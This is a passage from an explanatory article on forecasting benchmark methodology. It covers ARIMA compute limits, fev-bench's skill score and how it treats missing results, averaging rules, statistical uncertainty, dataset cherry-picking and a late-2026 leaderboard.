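**Shorter histories.** With the orders fixed, the time to fit an ARIMA model grows in proportion to the length of the series. Neupane fitted ARIMA to only the latest 730 days, about half the history available at the first origin. AutoARIMA still tied with AutoETS, which had no such limit, but the effect of the cap is unknown because ARIMA was not also run without it. On the monthly series that Ebrahim and colleagues shortened, AutoARIMA lost little accuracy with 96 observations but a lot with 24. The effect of shortening depends on how many seasonal cycles remain. Five weeks of Traffic data hold 35 daily cycles but only five weekly ones.

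Networks can also do well with less data. Zeng and colleagues trained two transformers on one year of the Traffic dataset instead of the full training period of about 17 months, and the error fell in seven of eight cases. They suggest that a complete year may show the seasonal patterns more clearly than a longer period that includes a partial year.

**Capped orders.** Petropoulos and colleagues measured how much a larger ARIMA search improves accuracy. They took 50,045 monthly series from three M competitions, tried every combination of orders up to a cap on p + q + P + Q, and forecast 18 months ahead. The interval score in the table is the width of a 95% interval plus a penalty for values outside it, and lower is better.

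| Cap | Order combinations | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 8.97 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 8.73 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.933 | 8.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 8.76 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.932 | 8.80 | 16 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 9.11 | 255 |

Raising the cap from 2 to 5 barely changes accuracy but increases the running time more than a hundredfold, from about two hours to about nine days on one core for all 50,045 series. Larger caps take longer because there are more combinations to try and because the larger models, especially those with high seasonal orders, are slower to fit. The usual stepwise search skips most combinations, so a cap would save less time there.

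The same paper cut the exponential smoothing family from the 15 models that R tries by default to eight. The time per series fell by 54%, and the MASE improved from 0.947 to 0.942. Dropping models can improve accuracy because the selection program has fewer chances to pick one that fits the past by luck.

These results come from monthly series, most of which are short. On ten hourly electricity series of about 120,000 observations, Wang and colleagues raised the caps from 5 to 8 for p and q, from 2 to 4 for P and Q, and from 5 to 10 for their sum. This lowered ARIMA's MASE by only 1.5%, from 1.430 to 1.409, but improved the interval score by 31%. It also took 26 times as long to run. A low cap is therefore fairly safe for point forecasts, but riskier for intervals on long series.

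**Approximate fitting.** Fitting ARIMA by maximum likelihood is exact but slow on long series. A faster method, conditional sum of squares, treats the first few values as given and minimises the squared one-step errors on the rest. In a series of thousands of observations, the first few values have little effect, so the two methods should give similar coefficients. R's program can use the approximation while it compares orders and then fit the chosen model exactly. Wang and colleagues used the fast method throughout, partly because the chosen model is sometimes rejected after exact fitting and another has to be fitted, which makes running times unpredictable.

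Wang and colleagues also split each long series into 150 pieces of about 800 hours. They fitted a separate ARIMA to each piece, rewrote all 150 as long autoregressions, and averaged the coefficients, giving less weight to pieces that fitted badly. This took 1.2 minutes instead of 5.2 and lowered the MASE by 9%, from 1.430 to 1.297. They attribute the lower error to letting the model differ from one period to another. However, the score covers a single four-month forecast of ten series, two of which are totals of others. Over the first 1,000 hours, the split version was slightly less accurate than ordinary ARIMA. Benchmark horizons end at 720 hours, so at those horizons the method would probably save time without improving accuracy.

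### What the missing ARIMA column would have cost

Zeng and colleagues could have settled a lot by running ARIMA on their nine datasets, including Traffic. They write that a page limit moved their discussion of non-transformer methods to the appendix, which describes ARIMA and exponential smoothing in a few sentences, without scores or timings. Their only objection to such models is that they take considerable expertise to build, and they don't cite running time as a reason for leaving ARIMA out. The expertise objection was weak by 2022, when software to choose ARIMA orders automatically had been available for 14 years.

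The nine datasets contain 1,247 series in all. Fitting each series once and updating at each origin would fill all 36 cells of an ARIMA column. At five minutes per fit, the upper end of what Wang and colleagues report for R's program on 800-hour series, the fits would take a little over four days on one core, or about three and a quarter hours on 32. Longer histories and the updates would add time, but a research group that can train five transformers on the same data has enough computing power for both.

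## Handle missing results and average the scores

Even with a sensible refitting schedule, some runs don't finish. AutoARIMA may be too slow for a dataset with 30,000 series, and a network may run out of memory. The evaluator must then decide how to handle the gaps in the results table before averaging the scores. fev-bench, which Shchur and colleagues built at Amazon, has explicit rules for both steps, and its tables show how those rules affect statistical models.

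### fev-bench and the skill score

fev-bench has 100 tasks, ranging from minute-by-minute server loads to yearly life expectancy. Each task has between one and 20 test windows, with fewer windows for datasets that have many series. In 46 tasks, the data include covariates, which are extra inputs such as holidays or promotions. Covariates matter a lot: on the 42 tasks where they change over time, the pretrained model Chronos-2 scores 47.0% with them and 40.9% without.

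A statistical model has six hours per task. If any model runs out of time or crashes, fev-bench substitutes the error of the seasonal naive forecast. It then calculates a skill score:

S = 1 − [ clip(E₁/B₁) × clip(E₂/B₂) × … × clip(E_R/B_R) ]^(1/R)

Eᵣ is the model's error on task r, Bᵣ is the seasonal naive forecast's error on the same task, and R is the number of tasks. The clip function keeps each ratio between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme result can't dominate the average. A score of 0 means the model is as accurate as the seasonal naive forecast. Without clipping, a perfect forecast would score 100%. The main error measure is the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which scores nine quantiles of the predicted distribution and uses the same divisor as MASE.

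A model whose error is 0.7 times the reference error on every task scores 30%. If it times out on 10 of the 100 tasks, its ratios on those tasks become 1, the geometric mean rises to 0.7^0.9 = 0.725, and the score falls to 27.5%. Another model with a ratio of 0.72 on all 100 tasks scores 28% and ranks higher, although it was less accurate on every task that both models completed.

### Five rules for a missing result

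The choice of rule can change which model wins. In an invented example, a network's errors on four tasks, relative to the seasonal naive forecast, are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. ARIMA's are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75 on the first three, and it times out on the fourth, which has the most series. A version of ARIMA that is fitted once per series needs less compute and has a relative error of 0.65 on the fourth task.

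| Rule for the fourth task | ARIMA | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | no average | 29.1% |
| Drop it for ARIMA only | 21.7% | 29.1% |
| Drop it for both models | 21.7% | 20.4% |
| Substitute seasonal naive | 16.8% | 29.1% |
| Substitute the cheaper ARIMA | 25.3% | 29.1% |

Leaving a cell blank correctly shows that a result is missing, but readers will average the filled cells anyway. This drops the task for one model only, so the averages compare scores from different sets of tasks. Here it hurts ARIMA, because the missing task is the one where it is easiest to beat the reference. If the missing task were a hard one, ARIMA would benefit.

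**Dropping the task for all models** means they are all compared on the same tasks again, and ARIMA now wins. But the comparison no longer covers large datasets, because ARIMA runs too slowly on them. Shchur and colleagues reject both kinds of dropping for tasks that overlap with a model's training data, and their argument also applies to timeouts. On a public leaderboard, every slow entry would permanently remove a task for all the other models.

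Substituting a reference forecast keeps the set of tasks fixed and penalizes failure, but the score then mixes accuracy with speed. Substituting a version of the same model that needs less compute gives the best estimate of what ARIMA could do on the large task. The evaluator should label that cell, since its model differs from the one in the rest of the row.

Evaluators also mix these rules. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a pretrained model for tabular data, uses three approaches on different benchmarks. In one, it fills gaps with the scores of a simple nearest-neighbour method and prints the number of filled cells beside each bar. In another, it drops five datasets for all models because rival models couldn't run on them. In a third, it keeps only the published methods that completed all 324 runs. In forecasting, the third approach would exclude ARIMA, which most long-horizon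 papers also left out.

### The failures on fev-bench

The table shows results for the statistical models and a few others. The time is the median over tasks, for 100 series and one test window.

| Model | Skill (SQL) | Skill (MASE) | Seconds | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0.8 | 0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 29.8% | 109.4 | 1 |
| TFT | 32.2% | 20.5% | 828.8 | 0 |
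| DeepAR | 29.1% | 17.5% | 1,113.5 | 3 |
| AutoARIMA | 21.3% | 11.6% | 20.1 | 4 |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 16.4% | 146.9 | 4 |
| AutoETS | −26.8% | 2.3% | 3.5 | 3 |

All 11 failures of the statistical models were timeouts. At its median speed, the ensemble can make about 14,700 forecasts in six hours, counting one forecast per series and window. Five of the 100 tasks need more than that, and the ensemble failed on four. TFT, a transformer trained on each dataset, has a much slower median speed but never timed out, probably because it needs only one training run for all the series. The median time per 100 series is therefore a poor predictor of which models will fail on large datasets.

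Networks fail for other reasons. TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of Prior Labs' table model, ran out of memory on one task, and DeepAR produced invalid numbers during training on three tasks. Shchur and colleagues reduced the batch size of another network, Toto, to keep it from running out of memory. For networks trained on each dataset, they substituted the seasonal naive forecast in windows with too little training data, and the failure column apparently doesn't count these substitutions.

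The four timeouts lowered AutoARIMA's skill score only slightly. It works out at 22.1% on the 96 tasks AutoARIMA completed, against 21.3% overall. Even if its error on the other four tasks had been 1% of the reference, the lowest value the formula allows, it would have scored 34.5%, below eight of the nine pretrained models that Shchur and colleagues tested.

The same rule slightly raises AutoETS's score, from about −27.8% on the tasks it completed to −26.8%, because it replaces missing results with the seasonal naive forecast, which does better than AutoETS on average. A submitter could exploit this by reporting a crash on every task where a model did badly. To prevent this, evaluators should set the time limit in advance and keep the logs of failed runs.

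An in-use comparison should include the penalty for missing results, provided that the time limit and machine resemble the user's. A firm that needs forecasts by six in the morning cannot use a model that is still running at noon, and repeating last week's values is a realistic fallback. In a same-data comparison, the penalty is unfair because it lets speed affect a score meant to measure accuracy. A machine with four times as many cores could finish about four times as many ARIMA fits in six hours, and the skill score would rise even though the forecasts for the tasks already completed had not changed.

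To save time, Shchur and colleagues put the statistical models at a bigger, less obvious disadvantage by giving them only the last 1,000 steps of each series and capping the seasonal period at 200 steps. On hourly data, 1,000 steps are about six weeks. They allowed Chronos-2 up to 8,192 steps and TimesFM-2.5 up to 16,000. Thirteen tasks use one-minute or five-minute data, where a day is 1,440 or 288 steps. Both exceed the 200-step cap, so the statistical models probably didn't model a daily cycle on any of these tasks.

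The published scores don't show how much this hurt ARIMA, but a similar cut hurts pretrained models. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, limited four of them to 512 steps on 70 test configurations from GIFT-Eval. Error rose by 15.3% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6.2% for Moirai 2.0, while the change for Chronos-Bolt was too small to establish. The effect on ARIMA could be larger or smaller. The 21.3% is best read as the score of AutoARIMA run with reduced compute.

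In a new comparison, evaluators can reasonably try the full model first, then a faster version that keeps the seasonal period, and use the reference forecast only if both fail. The table should mark each substitution and include a second average over the tasks that every model completed. If the two averages rank the models differently, the ranking depends on how the evaluator treats speed.

### Test windows that disappear

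Some missing results don't show up as gaps. For example, code copied from Informer drops the last batch of test windows if it is incomplete. TFB, a forecasting benchmark published in 2024, drew attention to this practice. The number of windows lost depends on the batch size, which is usually chosen to suit the computer's memory.

Dropping the last incomplete batch removes one of the 2,785 test windows on ETTh1 at a batch size of 32, 97 at 128 and 225 (8%) at 512. On ILI, at a batch size of 128, it removes 42 of the roughly 170 test windows, about a quarter. If the code reads the windows in time order, the removed ones are always the latest.

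If the test code drops the incomplete batch, two networks with different batch sizes can be tested on different data. Keeping that batch fixes the problem, and counting the forecasts behind each score is a simple way to check for it. Evaluators who copy scores from older papers can't make that check, so they should be wary of small differences on short datasets.

### Ways to average

An arithmetic mean of raw errors depends mostly on the tasks with the largest errors. Averaging the ratios of each model's errors to a reference model's avoids this, but the average should be geometric. Suppose model A has half of model B's error on one task and twice B's error on another. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 whichever model is the reference, so the other model always looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way.

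For the same reason, the choice of reference affects the ranking of models that completed every task only through clipping. It also affects models with failures, because their missing results are filled with the reference's score.

Clipping limits the damage from a bad result but doesn't remove it. Five tasks at the upper limit of 100 are enough to lower the skill score to −26% for a model that otherwise ties with the reference. AutoETS may have this problem. Its skill score is −26.8% on quantiles but slightly positive on MASE, so its prediction intervals are probably poor and its median forecasts usable.

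Ratios are also undefined when the reference forecast has zero error. On BOOM, a benchmark of server-monitoring data, the seasonal naive forecast has zero error on 663 of 7,413 tasks (*A Verifier from the Past*, 2026). The leaderboard handles those tasks separately.

**Win rates.** A model's win rate is the probability that it has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half. It ignores the size of each win, so it is robust to extreme values. It also changes when other models join the comparison, as the invented example below shows. The first two columns give errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

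| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Win rate without C | Win rate with C | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% | 75% | 32.9% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 30.7% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.95 | | 25% | 27.7% |

A and B have the same win rate until C enters, and then A leads by 25 points, although neither model's forecasts have changed. The skill scores of A and B stay the same. Average rank has the same weakness as win rate, because the two always order the models the same way.

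To measure how often this happens in practice, Sikder and Pillutla replayed 226 updates to four forecasting leaderboards and looked for pairs in the top ten that swapped places although nobody had rerun either model. Rules that rank models against each other produced 43 such swaps, while rules based on each model's own scores produced none. ARIMA's win rate therefore falls whenever someone submits another good network, so win rates from different dates aren't comparable.

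Each fev-bench task counts equally in the average. If tasks were weighted by their number of series, the benchmark would mostly measure skill at forecasting Walmart's sales, because three tasks built from the M5 competition's Walmart data contain about 72% of all the series.

Shchur and colleagues also tried giving equal weight to each of six frequency groups, from minutes to quarters and years. They describe the ranking as nearly identical, which is true of the leading models. But the statistical ensemble overtook TFT, a neural model, on win rate, rising from 45.5% to 52.7% while TFT fell from 51.4% to 45.5%. The 17 monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks make up a third of this average instead of 17%, and statistical models often do well on such short series. TFT still led the ensemble on skill score, but by 3.7 points instead of 11.5.

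Both weightings are valid. A user with monthly data should look at the monthly tasks, and a paper that makes a general claim should show that the claim holds under different weights.

### How small a difference counts

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the problems users might have, and another sample would give somewhat different averages. fev-bench estimates this uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. It draws 100 tasks at random from its 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the comparison between two models. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

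A paired test can detect a difference between two models even when their confidence intervals overlap. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports overlapping 95% intervals for the fev-bench skill scores of its model (42.9–52.2%) and TimesFM-2.5 (37.9–47.4%). But a paired test that compares the two models task by task puts the probability of such a consistent lead arising by chance below one in a million. Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty, which both models share, as it does for sampled series.

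The bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as independent, but some are related. Four use the same electrical transformer data (ETT) at different frequencies, and 15 come from one collection of server data. Sikder and Pillutla sort the 100 tasks into 39 families. If scores within each family were perfectly correlated and the families were equal in size, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times (√(100/39)) the one calculated by assuming 100 independent tasks.

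They then ask how large a real difference must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time. On fev-bench, it must be 3.6 times the typical gap between neighbours in the top ten, and their test can't separate any of the nine neighbouring pairs. On GIFT-Eval, which has 97 configurations from only 28 datasets, it must be 6.8 places in average rank, while neighbours are typically 0.91 apart. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

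Differences between families of models can be much larger. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 and AutoARIMA are 26 points apart, nearly three times the width of Chronos-2's confidence interval, so chance in the choice of tasks doesn't plausibly explain the gap. However, a confidence interval doesn't account for a handicap that affects every task, such as ARIMA's shortened history.

### Choosing the datasets

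Even a careful average is misleading if the datasets favour one model. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of datasets alone could improve a model's ranking. They ran 13 models, seven classical and six neural, on a varied collection of common benchmark datasets, then looked for the subsets on which each model ranked highest.

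With four datasets, a typical number in published papers, six of the 13 models (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% of the models could reach the top three. Informer could come first on as many as five well-chosen datasets, though its rank varied from first to last across the full collection.

These are best cases for each model. There are hundreds of ways to choose four datasets from the collection, and a model counts if just one of them favours it. The study therefore shows how much choosing datasets could affect the results, but doesn't estimate how often authors choose them this way. Roque and colleagues also count the monthly, quarterly and yearly series of M3 and M4 as separate datasets, and rank the models on sMAPE alone.

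The result is still a good reason to distrust a win on three or four datasets, especially when authors chose them after seeing the scores. Evaluators can also select datasets unintentionally, for example by running time when they drop every dataset that ARIMA can't finish. NHITS and ETS had the best median ranks in the study, but ETS's ranks varied less, so a small selection of datasets is less likely to misrepresent ETS than NHITS.

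With almost no extra effort, the evaluator can settle the list of datasets before running any model and recalculate the average with each dataset left out in turn. If removing one dataset changes the winner, the write-up should name that dataset.

### The fev-bench order in late 2026

*TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from around October 2026, when it had 31 submissions. The table gives the top seven and the main statistical entries.

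| Place | Model | Skill (SQL) | Skill (MASE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TimesFM-3 | 49.0% | 37.8% |
| 2 | ChakraTS | 48.1% | 36.9% |
| 3 | Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| 4 | Lingjiang 2.0 | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| 5 | t0-beta | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| 6 | TiRex-2 | 45.5% | 33.7% |
| 7 | Toto 2.0 | 44.4% | 32.5% |
| 24 | AutoARIMA | 21.3% | 11.6% |
| 26 | Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| 29 | AutoETS | −26.8% | 2.3% |

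Liu and colleagues' own system scores 51.2%. For each task, it uses a coding agent to write and test custom code around TimesFM-3, so it isn't an off-the-shelf pretrained model. An agent could do the same for ARIMA, but the leaderboard's statistical entries didn't use one.

Newer pretrained models came out in November. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduces ci-proto XL, which has a higher skill score than any earlier pretrained model on both measures. Sikder and Pillutla found that another new model, Timestral, ranked fourth among 40 entries.

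A model's exact rank means little. The top five models in the table are within 2.3 points of one another, and ChakraTS and TimesFM-3 swapped second and third place in mid-October when an unrelated model entered. Rank also depends on which models are counted. t0-beta is fifth in the table above, but *t0* (2026) ranks it third in September among released models that forecast without further training.

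The gap between the leading pretrained models and the statistical ones is much larger than any of these shifts. But the leaderboard's statistical scores are identical to those in Shchur and colleagues' tables, so they evidently come from the same runs. The leaderboard has added several stronger networks since those tables, while its AutoARIMA still uses only 1,000 steps of history.
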